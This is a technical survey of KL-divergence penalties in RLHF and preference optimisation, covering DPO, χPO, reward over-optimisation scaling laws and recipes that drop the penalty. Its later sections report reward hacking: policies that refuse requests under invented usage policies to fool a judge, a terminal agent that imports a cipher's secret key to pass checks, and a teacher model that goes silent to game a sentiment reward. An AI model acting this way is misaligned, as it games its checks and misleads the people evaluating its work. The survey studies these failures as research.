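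$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

χPO penalises chi-squared divergence and KL together. Repeating the DPO derivation with this penalty changes only the link function, which converts probability ratios into rewards. For a ratio $z$, DPO uses $\log z$ and χPO uses $z + \log z$. χPO also clips the difference between the implied rewards of the two responses being compared.

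The extra $z$ term increases the penalty on large ratios. With rewards between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. Under the mixed penalty, the maximum is of the order of $1 + R/\beta$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

In one of Huang's examples, the reference policy gives probability 0.5 to a decent response with a true reward of 0.5. It gives 0.005 to each of two rare responses, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and the remaining 0.49 to a worthless response. The data include neither rare response, so the learner has no evidence about which is better, and it favours the bad one. At β = 0.1, DPO gives the bad rare response a probability of 0.60, and the average true reward falls from 0.255 to 0.20. χPO gives it 0.03 and the decent response 0.93, for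 an average of 0.47. Tuning β raises DPO's average to about 0.42 at best.

The guarantee for χPO compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\tilde\pi$. With a suitable β, the shortfall in true reward is at most of the order of

$$V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\tilde\pi} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $C^{\tilde\pi}$ is the coverage coefficient of $\tilde\pi$, $n$ is the number of pairs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can represent, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, and $V$ bounds the differences in implied reward. This is a single-policy guarantee, because the data need to cover only the policy used for comparison. DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover every policy that training might produce. With enough data, χPO should therefore match any policy that the data cover well, including the reference itself.

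The factor $e^{2R}$ makes the bound loose for large rewards, and assuming a bound on $V$ excludes much of the problem with unseen responses. A policy that put 99% of its probability on C in the earlier example would violate that assumption, but the χPO loss would not prevent it. The loss would still be lower for the better policy, at 0.009 for Policy 1 and 0.070 for Policy 2.

### When the reference prefers the rejected response

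Staying close to the reference is a mixed blessing if the reference ranks responses wrongly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write $\delta_\pi$ for $\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$, which is positive when a policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective,

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

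If $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is −20 and the reward term adds 10, the optimal policy still favours the rejected response by 10 nats. The DPO loss falls as soon as $\delta_\pi$ rises above −20, so a model can keep lowering the loss while still ranking the pair wrongly. IPO has the same weakness. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the IPO loss can be zero on a wrongly ranked pair if $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is below $-1/(2\tau)$.

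Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive for every pair. This conflicts with Gheshlaghi Azar's proof that the two share an optimum whenever the Bradley-Terry model holds, with no condition on the reference. The results differ because of the number of labels per pair. When a pair has enough labels to show that, say, 80% of people prefer one response, DPO's optimal log-ratio is finite and matches RLHF's, even if $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is negative. In Yang's argument, DPO increases $\delta_\pi$ without limit, which happens when each pair has a single fixed label. In that case, DPO departs from RLHF even if $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive for every pair.

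The condition is more useful as a test of whether the penalised optimum ranks a pair correctly. It failed for 45.5% of pairs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at β = 0.1. The reward term averaged 0.20, while $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ had a standard deviation of 46.7, so the optimum nearly always ranked a pair as the reference did. Part of that spread probably comes from differences in length, since a longer response has a lower total probability even if it is better.

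Yang's team propose two repairs. Constrained preference optimisation (CPO) adds a reward for a larger $\delta_\pi$, which makes the DPO loss require an extra margin on each pair. The formula for the margin contains the inverse of each response's reference probability. For whole responses this would be astronomically large, so the code presumably rescales it. The second method, E-CPOC, imposes an explicit constraint on every pair:

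$$\delta_\pi(x, y_w, y_l) \ge \gamma$$

E-CPOC subtracts $\beta\Phi$ from $\beta h$ in the DPO loss, where $\Phi = \tfrac{1}{\kappa} \log\big(1 + e^{\kappa(\gamma - \delta_{\mathrm{ref}})}\big)$ and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the margin responds. With a target margin $\gamma = 1$ and a reference margin $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = -20$, $\Phi$ is about 21, enough to move the pair's margin from −20 to 1. The constraint guarantees a ranking, so it can force the model further from its reference. The underlying objective still includes KL as a fixed penalty. The paper analyses E-CPOC only in theory.

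They tested CPO by fine-tuning the reference on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then training on the rest. DPO's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 15.5% to 17.2%, and CPO's were 24.3% to 27.6%. With the original reference, under a different judge model, the gap was only 26.6% to 25.1%. A margin therefore helps most when the reference is poor and staying close to it is least desirable.

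### Where DPO works well

DPO's main advantage is simplicity, since it skips the reward model and text generation and has few settings to tune. It can also get more reward than other methods for the same KL divergence from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using pairs of its own outputs ranked by a sentiment classifier. Across 22 runs with various methods and settings, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL, even compared with PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

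DPO also did well with human preferences. With GPT-4 as the judge, a 6-billion-parameter model trained with DPO beat human-written summaries of Reddit posts about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. These results are from small models in 2023, and PPO implementations have improved since.

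The sentiment experiment suited DPO because the preference pairs came from the model being trained, so they covered the kind of text it was likely to write. When the pairs come from another model, Rafailov et al. recommend first fine-tuning the model on the preferred responses and using the result as the reference. This brings the reference closer to the data, but the policy can still move away from the data during training.

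Developers can fix that by letting the current policy write new pairs and having people or a judge model rank them. In Song's proof, the unseen response ended up with a probability of 9.5%. If the policy then wrote fresh pairs, about 17% of them would compare that response with one of the other two, and the labels would show whether its new probability was justified. Song and colleagues cite two 2024 experimental comparisons that support this approach. Tang and colleagues found that training on fresh samples consistently beat training on a fixed dataset. Tajwar and colleagues found that a contrastive loss such as DPO's worked best with fresh samples. However, refreshing the data requires generating and ranking text during training, which DPO was designed to avoid.

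## Does staying close to the reference model prevent reward over-optimisation?

Staying close to the reference policy delays reward over-optimisation but does not prevent it. In the best-known experiment, a KL penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. KL measures how unlikely a change is under the reference policy, which is a poor guide to how wrong the reward is for the changed outputs, so a policy can sometimes exploit a very large reward error while increasing KL by only a few nats.

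### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward model

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters is expensive, because every stage of training needs new ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy.

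They optimised with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ involves no training. It samples $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation continued. If $d$ is the square root of the KL from the reference, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

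$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and between proxies. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and by 25 nats the gain has fallen to zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Its formula cannot hold very close to the reference model, because the slope becomes infinite there.

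Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trial and error, but they tested the best-of-n formula on new data. They settled on it using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ under reinforcement learning, so the gold score peaked at a higher value and a larger KL. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

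### The KL of best-of-n

The KL of best-of-n sampling has an exact formula. Give each response a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower on the proxy. The rank of a single sample is uniformly distributed, and the rank of the best of $n$ samples has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

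The formula gives a KL divergence of 0.64 nats for the best of 4, 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 nats for the best of 60,000. It assumes that responses never repeat or tie. If they do, the true divergence is lower.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold score and to over-optimise. Without a KL penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised, since some changes to a policy can increase KL without affecting the reward. A KL budget that suits one training method may therefore be too loose or too tight for another.

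### A KL penalty works like early stopping

In separate runs, the team varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL distance from the reference, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a lower KL, much as early stopping would.

At a given KL, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised ones, but their gold scores were not measurably higher. The closed-form optimum derived earlier suggests why. It is the policy with the most proxy reward for its KL, and its formula does not include the true reward. An explicit KL budget leads to the same optimum, so it should have the same weakness. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that shrinking the permitted region does not correct the objective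 that the optimiser maximises inside it.

Gao and colleagues also say that PPO's own limit on each update slows the drift from the reference, and that this seems to cause less over-optimisation than a KL penalty does, though they do not know why. Later results are mixed. CFPO preserved instruction-following better than a clipped method, but DPPO, which also limits only individual updates, still showed signs of reward hacking.

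The team mostly used default PPO settings and had seen some evidence that the finding about the penalty was particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how much false reward a policy can gain for a given KL. It writes the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error. The amount of false reward depends on how quickly the probability of extreme rewards falls as the rewards grow. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise, as the normal distribution is.

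Suppose errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the reference policy. Choose a high threshold $t$, and raise the total probability of all responses with rewards above $t$ to $c/t$, keeping their relative proportions. Each of these responses earns more than $t$, so together they add at least about $c$ to the average reward. If $Q(t)$ is their original probability, the KL is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{1}{Q(t)}$$

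When the tail is heavy, $\log(1/Q(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence approaches zero as the threshold $t$ rises, while the gain in reward does not shrink.

As an example, let the probability of an error above $t$ be $1/t^3$ and $c = 10$. The last column shows the most a policy could gain at the same KL if the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Original probability | New probability | KL (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Largest gain with normal error |
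|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 0.01 | 0.15 | 15 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.0001 | 0.0024 | 15 | 0.07 |
| 10 million | $10^{-21}$ | 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 15 | 0.008 |

A larger $c$ would give a larger gain, without limit. The policy behaves almost exactly like the reference nearly all the time, so the average true value hardly changes if true value is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

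If the error is normally distributed, the largest possible gain at a KL of $D$ nats is $\sqrt{2D}$ standard deviations. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves the same bound for normally distributed true rewards and uses it to explain why Gao's gold scores at first grow with the square root of KL.

A KL penalty does work if the error $X$ is light-tailed and independent of the true value $V$. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\, e^{X/\beta}$, so it favours high true value regardless of the error, and weakening the penalty always increases the average of $V$. If $V$ and $X$ are both normal with equal variance, half of the gain in $V+X$ comes from $V$.

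Under these conditions the true reward would never fall, yet Gao's gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the error depends on a response's quality. In one of their examples, $V$ is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with $V$ between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But nearly all responses with extremely high proxy scores are in this middle range and have large positive errors, so selecting for such scores leaves the average of $V$ at zero.

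The team also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the larger reward model's scores looked approximately normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring text found none worth exploiting. Producing the highest-scoring text it found 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a small part of the possible texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them.

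The danger is also limited to rewards without a maximum. A reward that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, for example, cannot have the tail that the theorem requires. Even without a maximum, the theorem shows only that bad policies exist near the reference. To find the one in the first row of the table, training would have to encounter a response that the reference produces once in a billion samples.

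### The reference is only an imitation

A language model imitates people imperfectly, so a policy can stay close to the model without staying close to the people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) shows that the difference can be unlimited. Suppose a person would never take some action, and a model of that person gives it a probability of 0.001. The model is still an excellent imitation, with a KL of 0.001 nats when averaged over the person's behaviour. A policy that takes the action 1% of the time has a KL of 0.014 nats from the model but an infinite KL from the person.

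Cohen and colleagues argue that a good imitator must give such actions some probability in new situations, because it has no evidence ruling them out. Their proof uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis, halving its weight for each extra bit needed to write it down.

Any hypothesis about how the imitated person behaves can be extended with the clause "after event E, do whatever earns the most reward". If the clause takes 20 bits to specify, the extended hypothesis has about a millionth of the original's weight. If E has never happened, both hypotheses have made the same predictions, so the data cannot distinguish them. A policy can then switch to maximising reward after E with a total KL divergence of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data barely helps, because there is always some simple event that has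 not yet happened.

No real system can run Solomonoff induction, so the team tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open model. They trained a policy to play a teacher in a conversation, with Mixtral as both the student and the reference model. The reward was higher when the student's replies were more positive in sentiment. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune because the policy either found a high-reward strategy despite the penalty or failed to learn at all. They therefore built a network whose total KL over the conversation cannot exceed a set budget, and used budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

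With 20 nats of KL, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model gave its empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few silent turns. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL. With 10 nats, the policy also shifted toward silence, but less completely. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

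This is unusually direct evidence about explicit constraints, because the budget held exactly and the policy still exploited the reward. A KL of 10 nats allows the policy to always produce a behaviour that the reference produces once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often. They also found that silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, and they advise developers to think about total KL instead of KL per token. However, the sentiment reward was crude, and the experiment covers only a handful of training runs.

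One proposed remedy is a "pessimistic" imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person being imitated and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the set includes the true model, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the person, so a limit on the policy's KL divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. The imitator's probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a human for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model.

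### Penalising rare behaviour more heavily

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace KL with chi-squared divergence, which χPO also uses for preference data. Here $\chi^2$ is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the trained policy's own behaviour, minus 1. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ under the reference policy. If $\Delta$ is the change in each reward, in standard deviations, then

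$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

To see why, we can scale both rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is then $r$ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Subtracting the error's largest possible contribution from the proxy gain leaves $r$ times the guaranteed true gain.

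With a correlation of 0.8 and a $\chi^2$ of 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, but a proxy gain of 0.6 doesn't guarantee any true gain. The bound requires only finite variance, so it also covers many heavy-tailed errors. In the first row of the earlier table, the KL is 0.15 nats but $\chi^2$ is about 100,000, so even a weak chi-squared penalty would rule that policy out.

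Laidlaw and colleagues also change the divergence in their bound to compare occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. In one of their tests, a policy controls a simulated diabetic patient's insulin. Slightly smaller doses hardly change the distribution of actions, but a penalty on occupancy detects them because over time they move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

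The table shows the median true reward over five runs in three of the five environments, using the best penalty strength for each method. A large reward model supplied the true reward for the language model.

| Penalty | Glucose control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| None | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
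| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −47.6 | −11.17 | Same as on actions |

Penalising occupancy instead of actions made a large difference in the simulators. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two are the same, so only the switch from KL to chi-squared can matter. Chi-squared was ahead of KL by 0.13 in that setting, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between runs with KL. The team expects occupancy to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which a developer would not have.

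### Staying where the reward model has data

Another approach is to measure distance from the reward model's training data instead of from the reference policy. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, train the reward model both to score the responses in its preference data and to predict their next tokens. They call a token unsupported if it would not occur at that point in such data. Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value during reinforcement learning and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged.

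The distinction between supported and unsupported tokens identifies where the reward model fails. Dai's team compared responses generated during training to the initial model's responses to the same prompts. When the responses contained only supported tokens, the proxy reward model agreed with the gold model about which was better 75.9% of the time. With unsupported tokens, agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above chance.

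They then trained Alpaca-7B against proxies of three sizes, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the gold standard. BSPO reached the highest gold reward with every proxy, ahead of a KL penalty, two methods that combine several reward models, and Moskovitz's constrained method. The constrained method held the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. BSPO's gold reward also continued to rise at KL distances where runs with a KL penalty were already over-optimising.

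This supports the view that no fixed KL limit matches the set of responses that the reward model scores accurately. A tight limit excludes good responses that the reward model could score accurately, while a loose one admits responses that it can't. BSPO still depends on the reward model being accurate on data similar to its training data, and Dai and colleagues note that BSPO may have no supported response for unfamiliar prompts.

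### Has Gao's result held on newer models?

The pattern of true quality rising and then falling has recurred in newer models, and in Dai's experiments a KL penalty again failed to prevent it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-model design with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its scores, then trained Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters against those judges. When the judges scored responses without reasoning first, the training reward kept rising while the gold judge's scores started to fall. The team found no performance improvement from a KL penalty, so they left it out by default.

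These results also expose a weakness of the gold-model method. Policies trained with reasoning judges got very high scores from the gold judge by deceiving it. They refused the request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and added an assessment praising the refusal. One such 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark that used a different judge, GPT-4.1. A rising gold score is therefore weak evidence of real quality once a policy can exploit the gold model too.

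If the penalty acts like early stopping, stopping at the right moment should do at least as well. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that, for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, stopping training when a detector found signs of reward hacking gave higher win rates than using a KL penalty with the same type of reward model, as judged by GPT-4.

Other work suggests that the direction in which the policy moves matters more than the distance. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalise the size of the policy gradient instead of KL. They reason that hacked rewards tend to be sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy causes a large change in reward. In one run, a small model learned school mathematics from a judge model, and its true accuracy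 collapsed as the gradient grew. The gradient penalty prevented the collapse. It also performed better than a KL penalty across their tests with reward models, rules and judges. Periodically resetting the reference, as DeepSeek did for R1, also moved the policy to regions where the reward was more accurate. Their theory assumes continuous actions, so the support for language models comes from the experiments.

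A KL penalty can even do harm when training would otherwise move the policy away from the reference model's faults. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes an experiment with verifiable rewards in which training was already making reward hacks rarer. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Researchers have tested the exact shape of Gao's curves less often. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against KL but does not fit a law to them. Aouad and colleagues studied how the best KL budget depends on the amount of preference data. Their theory predicts that the achievable true gain grows with

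$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget in nats. Beyond about $\log M$ nats, extra divergence brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Using 500 times as much data thus justifies only about 6 more nats.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when labels were noiseless. For the smallest proxy, a formula with plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well. They applied best-of-n sampling and reweighting to samples from the reference model rather than training a policy. The number of nats may not apply to reinforcement learning, which used far more KL than best-of-n in Gao's experiments.

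## Can the penalty toward the reference model be left out?

Developers can leave the penalty out when an automatic check supplies the reward, and many now do, though few have published a comparison of training with and without it. With β set to zero, clipping, small learning rates and training on the model's own samples still tend to keep the policy near its starting point. The main risk is that the model loses abilities that the reward does not test.

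### Why DAPO dropped the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), the open-source system with asymmetric clipping, removed the KL term from GRPO's objective. Its developers, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They considered the KL restriction unnecessary because a model that learns to reason at length can diverge a great deal from where it started, whereas RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model.

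This suggests that a penalty would hinder training, but it does not show that removing the penalty is harmless. The team's experiments do not show this either, because they did not test removing the penalty as a separate step. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 30% with plain GRPO to 50% as the team added five changes one at a time.

The type of reward is a better reason for leaving out the penalty. The DAPO team gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, because policies often learn to exploit learned reward models. They also had a language model rewrite the problems so that every answer was an integer. For example, an answer of the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$ became $a+b+c$. A policy can still reach the right integer by faulty reasoning, but a wrong integer earns −1 however the solution is written.

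The penalty also takes memory and computation, because the developer has to store a second model, the reference policy, and run it on every response to get its probability for each sampled token. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 GB. A copy of *Kimi K2* (2025), which has 1 trillion parameters, would take about 2 TB.

A good policy may not have to be far from the reference. If the reference solves a problem with probability $q$, the closest policy that always solves it keeps only the reference's correct responses, in their original proportions. The reverse KL of this policy from the reference is $-\ln q$, which is 4.6 nats for a problem the reference solves once in 100 attempts and 13.8 nats for one it solves once in a million. Over a response of 10,000 tokens, 13.8 nats is only 0.0014 nats per token. In practice, training usually moves the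 policy further than this minimum, because it also changes features of the text unrelated to correctness.

### What later recipes do

*UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to write very long solutions, followed DAPO in removing the penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5, an open Chinese model from 2026, was also trained without it "to accelerate RL improvement", and that Moonshot's Kimi models from K2 to K3 were trained with neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

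*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of reasoning models, states that Kimi's method does add a KL penalty, based on the $k_2$ estimator. But the survey appeared in May 2025, two months before the Kimi K2 report, so it describes an earlier Kimi model. It also includes a KL term in DAPO's objective that the DAPO team explicitly removed, so it is not a reliable guide to who uses the penalty. Unlike these developers, DeepSeek corrected the estimate of the penalty for *DeepSeek-V3.2*, as described earlier.

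Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without the penalty. In *Tmax*, they trained Qwen models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Lambert, a co-author, says that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero and limits each update with DPPO's mask instead.

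The team found other ways to reduce collapse, which often occurred after about 300 steps. They computed the model's final layer at higher precision, which reduced the mismatch between the generating and training programs, and sampled 32 responses per task instead of 8. They also made the simulated computers more reliable, and sometimes this was enough for training to run smoothly up to 1,000 steps instead of collapsing at 300. According to Lambert, instability increased when a task took more than 10 turns and was absent below 5. He attributes the instability to drift from the sampling policy, which a penalty toward the reference addresses only indirectly.

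The same project shows that an automatic check can be easy to exploit. When Ivison and colleagues had a judge model review their 14,601 original tasks, it marked 76.4% as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9% as leaking the answer. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 65.6% on one terminal benchmark after training on the repaired tasks, compared with 59.8% after training on the unrepaired ones. The model trained on repaired tasks still sometimes cheated in tests. For example, when asked to break a cipher, it imported the secret key from the cipher's own code.

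A small KL penalty would do little to discourage such shortcuts. With β = 0.001, the penalty for always taking a shortcut that the reference model takes once in 100 attempts can be as little as 0.0046 units of reward, while passing the check typically earns 1.

### Keeping the penalty but moving the reference

ProRL and DeepSeek's R1 kept the penalty but periodically reset the reference to the latest policy. Resets make the penalty limit the speed of drift instead of the total. If training reaches the penalised optimum before each reset, every stage applies the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ once more, and after $n$ stages the policy is

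$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{n\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original reference. A single stage with a coefficient of $\beta/n$ would give the same policy. In the three-response example with β = 2, the policy is 0.12 nats from the original reference after one stage, 0.68 after two and 2.37 after four. Resets therefore let a long run keep improving, but the policy can end up as far away as it would with a much weaker penalty. The developer also still has to store the second model.

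Matrenok and colleagues give a theoretical reason to keep the penalty. Without a KL term, the objective has no well-behaved optimal policy, because policies that earn the same reward are equally good under it. They also cite research suggesting that carefully designed KL penalties improve reasoning and stability.

Some evidence for a KL penalty concerns divergence from the sampling policy rather than from the reference model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, without its KL term, GRPO collapsed on tasks with sparse rewards and its error rose during training. The experiments trained models from scratch with no reference policy, so the term penalised divergence from the policy that had generated the batch. The result supports limiting each update when a batch is reused, but it does not show that a model needs to be kept close to its starting point.

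### What limits drift without a penalty

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that the objective contains no reference to the base model when β = 0. With rewards of 0 and 1, every policy that is always correct is equally good under this objective, including one that has lost all its other abilities. How training proceeds determines which of these policies the model reaches.

The settings for each update slow the policy's drift from the reference model but don't cap it. DAPO and *Tmax* both use a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, along with ratio clipping or a divergence mask.

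A reward with a maximum also helps, because a problem that the model solves in every attempt no longer contributes to the policy update. With a learned reward model, the updates continue however good the responses are. Lambert shows a run in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained without a penalty on about a million responses. The divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing, which he describes as healthy.

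Ivison's 9-billion-parameter model, trained without a penalty, also improved on tasks outside its training. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, rose from 46.2% to 55.3%. However, skill with a terminal also helps on these tasks, so the result is weak evidence about unrelated abilities.

### Does training on the model's own samples reduce forgetting?

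In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a fixed set of example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming.

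One study trained dozens of models with different settings, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and compared the best trade-offs each method could achieve between performance on a new task and performance on old ones. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task, but performance on the old tasks fell much more, especially when the model was trained on mathematics.

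Of the measurements the team then tested, the best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL between the original and trained policies, measured on prompts from the new task. This is useful because a developer can compute it without knowing which old abilities are at risk. The often-quoted result that KL explains 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$) comes from a small image classifier. In the language model experiments, $R^2$ was 0.71.

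The classifier was a three-layer network trained to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. The team then trained it to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for an image of an even digit, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Many different policies were fully correct on the new task, so the team could compare correct policies at different distances from the original policy.

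| Measure of change | $R^2$ for forgetting |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in the network's parameters, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

In a more direct test on the small network, the team calculated the set of correct labels that required the least KL from the original policy, then used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the policy a model ends up with matters more than the algorithm that produced it.

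Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses and lowers the probability of wrong ones. These differences could explain its smaller KL. The team tested them separately on the science questions. A method that trained only on the model's own correct responses behaved like GRPO, while a method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The difference in KL therefore came from training on the model's own samples.

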